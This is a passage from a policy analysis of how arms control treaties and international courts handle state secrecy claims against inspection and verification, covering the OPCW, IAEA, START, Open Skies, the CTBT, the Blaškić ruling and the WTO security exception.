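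According to UN News, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said on 19 December that the whole Council should judge the declaration using the inspectors' reports, rather than leaving it to individual members. If every member had accepted that, the ten who had only an edited copy would have lost little. But the American ambassador announced the same day that the declaration contained "material omissions" amounting to a further breach. He needed to persuade those ten governments, and they could not check his claim against the full text.

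## Which treaty rules protect secrets without ending verification?

The Security Council improvised its rules for editing Iraq's declaration in under two weeks and left the elected members no way to challenge a cut. Several treaties set such rules in advance. Some let a state hide things from inspectors only if it shows its compliance another way, and others cap how much it may hide. A few treaty exceptions let the state refuse on its own judgement.

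### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and had 193 parties by December 2025, according to SIPRI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections, most of which are routine visits to sites that a state has declared. In a challenge inspection, one party accuses another of a violation, and inspectors go to the place the accuser names, whether or not the accused state has declared it.

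The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, sets out the procedure:

1. **Request.** The accuser names the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion.
2. **Filter.** The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes three-quarters of its members, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
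3. **Notice.** The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. No inspector may be a national of either state.
4. **Perimeter.** The host may propose a wider boundary than the accuser drew, as long as it contains the whole of the original. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. Meanwhile the team watches the exits.
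5. **Access.** The host must let the team inside the original boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.
6. **Report.** The final report is due within 30 days. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

A host given the minimum notice can have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting the team in. That is enough time to clear an office but probably not to remove a production line unnoticed, since the team can inspect departing lorries. The team is not allowed to search people or private cars as they leave, so exit checks are much more likely to stop a reactor vessel than a notebook.

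### What the host may cover and what it owes

Once inspectors enter the site, the two sides negotiate managed access. *Managed Access* (Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert) traces the term's use in arms control to this convention, but *Introduction to Managed Access* (Wallace, 2011) lists earlier forms of the practice, such as European confidence-building visits in the 1980s.

The OPCW's text allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also restrict sample analysis to whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. It can ask inspectors to choose some buildings to inspect instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

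Letting inspectors choose buildings at random protects most of a site's secrets, but it is more likely to detect a large programme than a small one. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter five. If one building holds illegal work, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of choosing at least one of them is 60%.

In return for these protections, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. It must make the same effort to show that anything it has covered has no part in the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

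The most important limit is on subject matter. The host may protect information "not related to chemical weapons", so it can hide a radar or a drug company's process. On its face, this rule does not protect a recipe for nerve agent, however dangerous. A strict hazard claim is therefore a poor reason for keeping these inspectors out, because they came to find the dangerous information.

The convention deals with that danger after the inspectors have seen the material. Its Confidentiality Annex forbids OPCW staff to disclose what they learn, even after they leave the job, and limits access within the organisation to those who need it. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the site. The OPCW keeps the detailed evidence in an appendix and gives member states a more general report. The host can ask for cuts to the draft, again only on matters unrelated to chemical weapons, and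 OPCW staff decide whether to make them. A separate commission considers disputes over leaks that involve both a state and the OPCW. One weakness is that the OPCW accepts no liability if its staff leak something.

The access rules have two larger gaps. The first is a sentence that lets a host take whatever measures are "necessary to protect national security", without requiring that the secret be unrelated to chemical weapons. The host is not allowed to use this right to conceal a violation, but inspectors who are refused entry to a room can't tell whether it is doing so. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do the job, so other states at least get an independent account of what the host withheld.

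The second gap is that the restriction on samples only works if the lists of chemicals are complete. Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret, were not listed until June 2020, two years after the Salisbury poisonings. Before then, a host could have limited the analysis to listed chemicals and perhaps hidden a Novichok without breaking the rule on samples.

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the idea "uncharted territory". Member states have repeatedly asked the OPCW to stay ready for one, and its staff were still reporting on their readiness in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025). States have probably held back for political reasons. An accuser has to hand over its evidence, which may expose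 an intelligence source, and a search that finds nothing would help the accused. A request could also provoke another in return. Managed access has been used more, because the convention lets states apply the same rules during routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants.

### Deciding what to show first

Covers also make an innocent site look guilty. Baldwin's *A Systematic Approach for Implementing Managed Access at Sensitive Nuclear Facilities*, written at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, compares two ways of preparing for inspectors. Under "maximum access", the host covers its secrets and opens everything else. Inspectors then wonder what the covers hide, and what remains visible may not answer their question. Under "focussed access", the host first works out the minimum that would prove compliance, then arranges to show that and restrict the rest.

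Baldwin's example is a plant that makes a medical isotope by dissolving irradiated uranium in acid. A treaty might ban the plant from separating plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside international accounting. The chemistry is a trade secret and looks much like the start of a weapons process. Under maximum access, the owner stops work, covers the machinery and lets inspectors look through the windows, but they still can't tell which material the plant is separating. Under focussed access, inspectors check the design once. Cameras then watch the outside of the sealed cells, and a radiation detector checks everything that leaves through the product port. The plant keeps running, and its owner doesn't have to reveal the chemistry.

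This is a better plan for an honest host, but the host chooses the evidence, so a dishonest one would choose a test it could pass. Baldwin accepts that inspectors may reject the offer, and recommends holding practice inspections and agreeing on the method with the inspectorate beforehand. Wallace adds two simpler techniques. The host can take a measurement itself with an instrument the visitors have calibrated, and if the sides still disagree, they can record the dispute and photograph the object.

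### Article 7 and proliferation-sensitive information

Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets a state ask that nuclear inspectors be given only managed access, to stop proliferation-sensitive information from spreading. That information includes how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is closely related to what the inspectors are checking. A state can therefore cite a real information hazard as grounds for restricting inspectors' access, which the chemical convention mostly does not allow.

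Article 7 lets a state protect secrets only if the IAEA can still give credible assurance about the location and resolve any question about the state's declaration. A state may therefore conceal how a machine works, but not whether it is enriching undeclared uranium.

Other articles make this possible in practice. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough when inspectors are already visiting a site for certain other checks. It must give its reasons in writing. If a declaration appears inconsistent, the state can explain before inspectors ask for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors can usually take samples from surfaces and use radiation detectors. Covering a machine doesn't remove the dust around it, and dust samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium.

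Article 7 requires the agency and the state to "make arrangements", but it does not name anyone to decide if they can't agree. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which the protocol supplements, partly fills this gap. The agency's board can demand urgent action from the state without waiting for any dispute procedure to finish. If the board finds that the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the state to the Security Council, even without proof that the state built a weapon. This pressures a state that insists on secrecy to suggest something that would satisfy the inspectors, although Iran's case shows that a state can resist for a long time.

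Under the same agreement, a state that regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive can have inspectors study the design documents on its premises instead of sending copies to Vienna, as long as the inspectors can return to see them again. This addresses the fear of leaks from the agency's files while still letting inspectors examine the design.

### The centrifuge hall

The best example of a compromise over a real hazard predates the Additional Protocol and concerns the spread of centrifuge designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took designs home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

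But an operator could also make weapons-grade uranium in the centrifuge halls. Some governments wanted inspectors to stay outside and measure only the uranium going in and out. That would catch an operator who diverted declared uranium, but not one who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it further and took it out by another door. Disagreements over access to sensitive areas held up a standard approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

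In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. After two and a half years they settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes this as the best solution for commercial plants in countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

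Inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls, weighing and sampling containers of uranium. Between four and 12 times a year, for a plant of the size the six had in mind, they ask to enter the halls without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. They walk an agreed route and look for pipes or equipment that should not be there. They can also measure radiation from the pipes to check whether the gas inside is highly enriched. An instrument for this can give a yes-or-no result, so it need not reveal how well the centrifuges perform.

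The two hours are long enough to cover a sensitive machine or put away drawings, but too short to rebuild the pipework and remove the evidence. Like Brazil's 2004 settlement, the rule works because a violation would be visible outside the centrifuge casing, so inspectors don't need to see the secret inside it.

The number of visits greatly affects the chance of detecting illicit enrichment. Suppose an operator needs 30 days in a year to make highly enriched uranium and inspectors arrive at random. Four visits a year give about a 29% chance that at least one falls within those 30 days, and 12 give about 64%. These rough figures count only visits made during production. The chance of detection is probably higher, because enriched particles settle on surfaces, and the IAEA has used swabs to look for them since the 1990s.

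*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports another condition of the deal, that the approach should apply equally to every country with the technology. Otherwise a government could reasonably fear that inspectors were learning its company's secrets while a competitor's hall stayed closed to them. The arrangement covers only plants that a state has declared, so it does not help inspectors find secret ones.

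### Three direct limits on secrecy

Managed access leaves a lot to negotiation on the day. Negotiators of three other treaties instead wrote limits on secrecy into the text.

#### Missile test data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its designers. A rival that intercepts these signals, known as telemetry, can estimate how much the missile carries and whether it is a new type. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, each side relied on intercepted telemetry and satellites to check the other's compliance.

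SALT II allowed the two sides to encrypt missile test data, but banned withholding data "whenever such denial impedes verification". The United States and the Soviet Union soon disagreed about when encryption did that. The Soviet Union went on encrypting much of its data, and the Reagan administration accused it of violating the treaty. Soviet officials reportedly asked which measurements the Americans needed. American officials would not say, because the answer would have shown what their listening stations could pick up. The rule gave the two governments no way to settle the dispute without one of them revealing a secret.

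The START treaty of 1991 replaced that test with a much simpler rule. Each side had to broadcast all the measurements from a missile test and could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. It also had to hand over tapes of the broadcasts. These requirements had limited exceptions, but any encryption outside them was itself a breach, so neither side had to prove any longer that a particular piece of encryption impeded verification.

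The 2010 New START treaty required much less than START, with data from at most five launches a year. It has since expired without a replacement (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The START rule worked only while both rivals wanted to limit missiles.

#### Observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military activity. A flight plan may cover any point in the host country, including airspace the host has designated hazardous. The host can restrict a flight for safety but not for national security.

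States accepted observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty partly because it limits what the cameras can record. Ordinary photographs may not show detail finer than 30 centimetres, enough detail to recognise a tank but not to study its parts. The country being observed can examine the aircraft and its sensors beforehand and put its own staff on board. Every treaty member can obtain copies of the photographs.

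Removing national security from the list of acceptable reasons for restricting a flight probably changed which pretexts states used, though it did not prevent them. In September 2019, Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over part of a large military exercise, citing flight safety. The United States called the refusal improper. The rule still helped, because a claim that the air is dangerous at a certain time and place is easier to check than a claim about security. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia withdrew the following year.

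#### Restricted areas

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 limits how much land a host state can restrict during an inspection. After a suspicious tremor, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The host could declare parts of it restricted, but no single restricted site may exceed four square kilometres, and together they may not exceed 50, which is 5% of the largest possible search area. Restricted sites must also be at least 20 metres apart, so a host can't join them into one large block.

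Inspectors may place equipment up to the boundary of a restricted site and view all its open ground from there. If they credibly show that they can't do their job from outside, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks.

The cap on the area of restricted sites is well designed for its purpose. An underground explosion sends out shock waves and can leak radioactive gas, so inspectors may find evidence of it from outside a closed area. A cap on area would do much less against a violation that fits in one room. The host also chooses where the restricted sites go, and would presumably put one over whatever it least wanted inspectors to see. Nobody has used the rule, because the treaty has not entered into force and, as Mayhew and colleagues point out, on-site inspections cannot take place until it does.

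### When the state has the last word

Governments have also written exceptions that are hard for inspectors to challenge. Under a "self-judging" clause, the state that invokes the exception decides whether it applies.

#### The American refusal law

The clearest example is in the 1998 American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows the president to deny a request to inspect any U.S. facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The law does not require the president to offer inspectors an alternative.

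The argument for an escape clause is that the accuser picks the site. A hostile government could name an aircraft plant or an intelligence headquarters with no connection to chemical weapons, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council could stop the inspection. Covering sensitive items might not be enough if the building's layout were itself secret. Many senators were suspicious of the convention, and supporters could argue that a treaty with an escape clause was better than no treaty.

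The case against the US law is stronger than the case for it. The convention says that each party "shall permit" a challenge inspection, and it bars reservations to its articles. A government can't normally use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Managed access already allows covers, restricted samples and measures for national security, so the law adds little except the power to refuse without offering anything in return. Its standard, "may pose a threat," is also very easy to meet. Any other party could pass the same law, and the United States would then be poorly placed to complain if that party refused a US request for an inspection.

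No president is known to have used the power. Its main effect so far may be that states considering a request against the United States know it could be refused.

#### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The US Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, applies except where it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The protocol does not set up an outside body to review US exclusions. If the United States does let inspectors near such activities, it can also use managed access.

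This exclusion is easier to defend than the power to refuse a chemical inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and does not require it to accept inspections, so it broke no promise by accepting only some. The foreword to the model text, in the NPT Briefing Book, lets each nuclear-armed state choose measures, and says they should be consistent with its duties under Article I of the treaty, which forbids such states to help others get nuclear weapons. Inspectors come from many countries, so showing them how a warhead works could spread the knowledge the treaty is meant to contain.

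The objection is mainly about fairness and example. The United States presses other countries to accept the protocol in full, while inspections on its own territory can reveal little about whether it is keeping any promise. The harm is limited because the IAEA is not trying to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. The same wording would be far more damaging in an agreement that bound every party equally, because the activities most significant to national security would often be the prohibited ones.

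#### Fuel for naval reactors

Countries without nuclear weapons have their own exception. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, some wanted to keep that option, and navies do not let outsiders examine a submarine's reactor.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement allows a state to take nuclear material out of inspection while it uses the material for a permitted military purpose. The state must tell the agency what the activity is, promise not to use the material for weapons in the meantime, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

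To use the exemption, the state has to make an arrangement with the agency. The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore negotiate over when the material leaves and returns, but this paragraph gives it no right to see what happens in between.

No country had used the paragraph when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Under a plan published in 2023, Australia is to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new type with Britain. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Independent analysts estimate that each American attack submarine carries roughly half a tonne of it, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough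 that a bomb cannot be ruled out.

The three governments say that Australia will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Removing the fuel would be very difficult and would disable the submarine. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and it applies the Additional Protocol, so inspectors can look for secret plants elsewhere in the country. Under the partners' agreement on naval propulsion, in force since January 2025, Australia must have its IAEA arrangement in place before it receives the fuel.

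These are good reasons to think that Australia won't build a bomb, and most critics don't claim that it will. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2021 that the danger is the precedent. Another state could declare a submarine programme, remove highly enriched uranium from inspection and use the time to make a weapon. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors. A state that followed the precedent might make its own fuel, so the material would pass through factories and storage sites in forms much easier to divert than fuel inside a welded reactor.

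China also objects on legal grounds. It argues that the paragraph was not meant to cover a nuclear-armed state's transfer of weapons-grade material to a state without nuclear weapons, and that all the agency's members should settle the question together. The text does not mention such transfers. The submarines are most obviously meant to deter China, which gives it another motive for objecting but does not make its argument wrong.

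Strict inspections could still protect most of a submarine reactor's secrets. Inspectors could confirm how much uranium was in each sealed reactor unit before delivery, attach their own seals, and check at intervals that the unit was still in the submarine. They would not need to know the shape of the fuel or how quietly the reactor runs. Verification is harder during a long patrol, when inspectors cannot visit and the submarine's position is secret, although the crew could hardly take the reactor apart at sea.

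Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating the details in 2025, and the agency's chief, Grossi, has said he will take the result to its board. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine and has been negotiating a similar arrangement since 2022. It plans to make its own fuel, which would not arrive in a welded unit, so terms that are safe for Australia could leave much larger verification gaps in Brazil.

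## Who has ruled on disputed secrecy claims, and how?

When a state and an inspectorate disagree about what the state may hide, arms control treaties mostly leave them to negotiate. A political body can intervene, as the IAEA's board did when North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites, but its members are governments with their own interests. Judges and expert panels have examined secrecy claims more closely, mostly outside arms control. Their procedures differ most in whether the people deciding may read the withheld material.

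### A commission without a case

The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, has a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes related to Confidentiality, or Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of the organisation's five regional groups, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission mainly deals with leaks. Its *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) let a member state or the OPCW's director-general bring a case. Two states can also agree to take a confidentiality dispute there, and the annual conference of members can refer one. But every claim must describe a breach of the duty to protect confidential information, and the final report must state whether the breach occurred, who was responsible and what damage it did. A state that thought another was hiding too much would struggle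 to meet these requirements and would probably have to go to the OPCW's Executive Council instead.

Within its remit the commission has real powers. It can require the parties to produce documents and order steps to protect evidence at an inspection site. It can appoint independent experts, although a party can veto any expert who would see its secrets. Members sign secrecy agreements, meet in private and see only what they need for the case. They offer mediation first. A five-member panel can give a decision only if both sides have agreed to arbitration, and each side may nominate one of the five. (The OPCW revised these rules in November 2022, according to the document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page.)

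There is no public sign that anyone has ever used the dispute procedures of the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission. OPCW (2016) reported that the commission had received no disputes since its creation in 1997. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) still described its members as ready to act "if called upon". The members practise on invented cases. In May 2024 they rehearsed conciliation and arbitration, with help for the first time from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the commission's registry.

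OPCW (2025) counted ten incidents in 2024 in which member states mishandled confidential information, down from 25. The best-known breach came in 2019, when the press obtained internal documents that questioned the OPCW's findings about a chemical attack at Douma, in Syria. The director-general ordered an investigation under his own powers, and no state took the matter to the commission.

The OPCW also grants at least one request for secrecy that is hard to justify on grounds of danger. Its report for 2024 names seven of the eight states that had declared chemical weapons. It calls the eighth "a State Party" because that country asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. The country's declared weapons no longer exist, and outside experts have long identified it as South Korea, so publishing the name would hardly help anyone make nerve agent. Another member might reasonably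 object, but the commission's rules give it no obvious way to do so.

### Two governments in a closed room

American and Soviet negotiators never gave outsiders a say over their nuclear treaties. Each treaty set up a commission where either government could raise complaints, starting with the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972. Each side chose what to show the other, and only the two delegations saw it. The commission could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. It had no set test for deciding disputes and did not vote on them, so a dispute ended when both governments were satisfied or one gave up.

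This worked fairly well for small disputes between governments that wanted the treaty to last. From 1973 the United States put large shelters over some of its Minuteman missile silos while rebuilding them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites, which the first strategic arms agreement forbade. The Americans said the shelters were only there to protect the work from the weather. Both statements could be true, since the shelters could do both. The two governments settled the dispute without having to decide what the Americans had intended. After several years of discussion, the United States cut the shelters to about half their size, and SALT II later banned any silo shelter that impeded verification.

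The commission did much worse when one side was lying. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Soviet officials maintained through years of meetings that this one was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The commission had no power to inspect the site or rule on the explanation, and the admission came because politics in Moscow had changed. The commission also failed to settle the dispute over encrypted missile data.

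A commission of this kind also depends on both sides attending. The New START commission last met in October 2021, more than four years before the treaty expired.

Settling disputes in secret lets officials explain a sensitive programme to a rival without explaining it to everyone else, and back down without public embarrassment. This suits two governments with comparable power and good satellites. In a treaty with many parties, though, most members would have to rely on a settlement among governments that had seen more than they had, as the Security Council's elected members did in 2002.

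### The Blaškić ruling

The clearest rejection of a state's right to judge its own secrets came from the ICTY, the tribunal the UN Security Council created to try war crimes from the Yugoslav wars. In January 1997, one of its judges ordered Croatia to hand over documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Croatia objected that only a state can determine what its national security requires. It cited the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had only noted Britain's refusal to produce naval documents.

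The tribunal's appeals judges dismissed the objection that October, for three reasons. First, the tribunal's statute obliged states to comply with requests for documents, whereas the ICJ's statute allows that court to "call upon" states for them. Second, the obligation had no exception for security. Third, a war crimes trial may depend on military documents because they show who gave orders to whom, so a state that could withhold them at will could make such trials pointless. The judges added that Australian and New Zealand laws letting those governments refuse requests on security grounds did not seem fully consistent with the statute. Much the same criticism could be made of the American law that lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection.

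The judges accepted that some security concerns are legitimate, and suggested a form of closed review to deal with them:

1. The state submits the documents to a single judge. It supplies certified translations if necessary, so that the tribunal's translators do not have to see the text.
2. The judge reads the documents and hears the state in private, without the other side and without a transcript.
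3. The judge gives back any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance is outweighed by a legitimate need for secrecy. The tribunal keeps no copy.
4. The state may be allowed to black out parts of the remaining documents, but a senior official must sign a statement explaining why.

As an exception, a state acting in good faith may withhold one or two documents even from the judge if they are extremely sensitive and barely relevant. The responsible minister must then sign a statement confirming that he has personally read the document, summarising it, and explaining why it matters little to the trial and why the state wants to withhold it. The judge can demand more detail. If the answers are unconvincing, the tribunal can formally find that the state has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council.

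That exception depends on how relevant the information is. A laboratory notebook that proved a treaty violation would be the most relevant document in the case, so a state could not keep it from the judge, however dangerous its contents. The judge would consider the danger only when deciding what the other side could see.

The procedure has weaknesses. When a judge hears only the state, nobody can point out what is wrong with its explanation, and a lawyer may not know whether a passage is dangerous. The tribunal returns some documents without filing them, so nobody can check later whether the judge was right to return them. A sealed deposit, in which an unaltered copy is locked away, would make that check possible but leave one more copy to protect.

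Closed review had been used before. The appeals judges cited a 1930s dispute in which the umpire of a German-American claims commission wanted to know whether the US Justice Department was right to keep its files from Germany. The attorney-general let him read many of them in confidence, and he agreed that Germany should not see them. In 1972 a tribunal for the staff of international organisations ordered UNESCO to produce confidential files in a dispute with an employee named Ballo. It read them privately, told him only its tentative conclusions, and decided the case without relying on them. In both cases, the party refused the files at least had confirmation from an outside reader that they were sensitive.

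#### What happened to the documents

Croatia called the 1997 ruling a victory because the judges had also quashed the original order, finding that the tribunal could not subpoena a state. It could still issue a binding order to one, but Croatia's ambassador to the Netherlands told the news agency Hina that the tribunal could not impose sanctions on a state that disobeyed and could only inform the Security Council.

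The ICTY sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in March 2000, and its appeals judges cut the sentence to nine years in July 2004, according to the tribunal's *Case Information Sheet "Lašva Valley" (IT-95-14) Tihomir Blaškić*. By then his lawyers had a large amount of new evidence. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, reported that the judges said this evidence was missing from the trial because Croatia had not cooperated and had opened its archives late, after President Franjo Tuđman died. Hina reported that the next president, Stjepan Mesić, said people who wanted to cover up a parallel chain of command had withheld documents relevant to the defence.

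Mesić had been a political opponent of Tuđman, and nobody has shown that these were the same papers the prosecutors had asked for in 1997. But if he was right, the secrecy protected the people in that chain of command rather than Croatia, and it harmed a defendant. The ruling, though strong, did not get the documents into the courtroom in time.

Governments gave themselves more protection when they designed the permanent International Criminal Court. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) notes that the Blaškić ruling may conflict with the protections in that court's treaty. Under Article 72, a state that still objects after consulting the court can usually refuse to hand over the evidence. The judges may report the state if they think it is breaking its obligations, and they may infer what the evidence would have shown. They have to use that second power carefully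 in a criminal trial, because an inference against the state could lead to the conviction of a defendant who had no control over its archives.

### Serbia's defence council records

The ICJ faced a similar question when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide. Bosnia wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army during the war. Serbia had given them to prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, but the tribunal had agreed to keep parts of them secret. Bosnia had redacted copies and asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the full text.

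The ICJ, which hears cases only between states, never ordered disclosure of the records. In its February 2007 judgment, it noted that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's public records. Bosnia's lawyer, Sakib Softić, described the court's reasoning the same way in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* The judges found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find that it had committed genocide or been an accomplice.

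In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, Al-Khasawneh (2007) argued that the full minutes could reasonably be expected to shed light on what Serbia's leaders intended and whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts, the two central questions in the case. He called the majority's reason for not requesting them "worse than its failure to act". The majority had written that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions from the blacked-out text. Al-Khasawneh replied that the statute requires the court to note a refusal, not the other side's suggestion, and that the court had then drawn no conclusions.

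He thought the court should have ordered disclosure of the full documents and, failing that, either shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or relied more freely on inference. He drew on the Corfu Channel case, which Croatia had cited for the opposite purpose. In that case, the ICJ said that a victim state often cannot get direct proof of what happened on territory another state controls, and should therefore be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". The argument also applies easily to weapons treaties, where the accused state nearly always controls the evidence.

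On the evidence available to the court in 2007, the dissent is more persuasive than the majority. The amount of other evidence Bosnia had was little help in determining what the redacted passages contained. The court could have examined them privately, using a method the Blaškić judges had described ten years earlier, but it never offered Serbia this option. If Serbia had refused such an offer, that would have been much stronger evidence against it than its refusal to give the minutes of its military leadership to a hostile neighbour.

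Serbia's reason also looks like a pretext, at least in part. A news report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* quotes unnamed lawyers involved in the Milošević trial. They said that officials from Belgrade had openly told the tribunal, in letters and meetings, that they wanted cuts to keep the minutes from harming Serbia's case at the ICJ, while also arguing for the cuts on grounds of "national security". The rulings that granted the protection were confidential, so outsiders could not read why the judges had accepted Serbia's claim. In 2009 the tribunal fined Florence Hartmann, a former spokeswoman for its prosecutor, €7,000 for revealing what two of its rulings on the matter contained.

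The missing passages might not have changed the result. In the later trial of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's former chief of staff, judges used the council's minutes mainly as evidence that Belgrade had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army. The ICJ had already accepted that Belgrade gave this support, but it thought Bosnia had failed to prove that Serbia directed the killings at Srebrenica. Minutes of formal meetings were perhaps never likely to record that.

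### A security exception that panels can review

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has examined how much discretion a self-judging clause gives a member. Under Article XXI of its main agreement on goods, nothing in the agreement prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Governments had argued since the 1940s about whether anyone could review a member's decision to use this exception.

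In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the WTO, where any member government can bring a case, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security measure. The three-member panel ruled in April 2019 that it did. It divided the clause into parts and applied a different test to each:

- **Was there an emergency?** The panel decides this for itself, on the evidence.
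- **What are the state's essential security interests?** The state decides, but it has to do so in good faith and explain the interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
- **Was the measure necessary?** The state decides this too, as long as the measure is a plausible way of protecting those interests.

Russia won, although it had told the panel very little and had described the emergency partly through a hypothetical example that resembled its conflict with Ukraine since 2014. The panel did not need secret information because it could fill in the rest from public sources such as UN resolutions. A panel judging a hazard claim about an unpublished discovery would have much less information to use.

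The test is lenient, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing sports coverage from a Qatari company. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar in an emergency, and that this explained some of the measures Qatar complained about. But it could not see how letting the broadcaster operate protected Saudi security.

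The United States rejects this approach. It told the 2019 panel that "which it considers" covers the entire clause, and that a panel can therefore only record that a state has invoked it. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency that would justify them. The American government said it would not remove the tariffs and that the WTO should not second-guess its security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of judges, so the rulings have had no legal force since.

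The words "it considers" must leave some decision to the state, which gives the American reading some support. But if they covered every part of the clause, the list of circumstances would serve no purpose, and the governments that wrote the list presumably wanted it to restrict something.

The 2019 ruling is of limited help on withheld information because it interpreted paragraph (b) of Article XXI, which covers trade measures. Under paragraph (a), no member has to furnish information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. That paragraph has no list of circumstances for a panel to check, so only the duty of good faith limits a member's refusal. Negotiators who copied this wording into an arms control agreement would lose most of the power to review security claims that the 2019 panel established.

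### How often do claims fail when someone checks?

International cases are too few to show how common unjustified secrecy is. The United States has better figures because people can appeal an agency's refusal to declassify a document. Anyone can request a review, and if the agency refuses both the request and a first appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the president's national security staff. They read the full document and decide whether it still meets the standards for classification. An agency that loses can appeal to the president.

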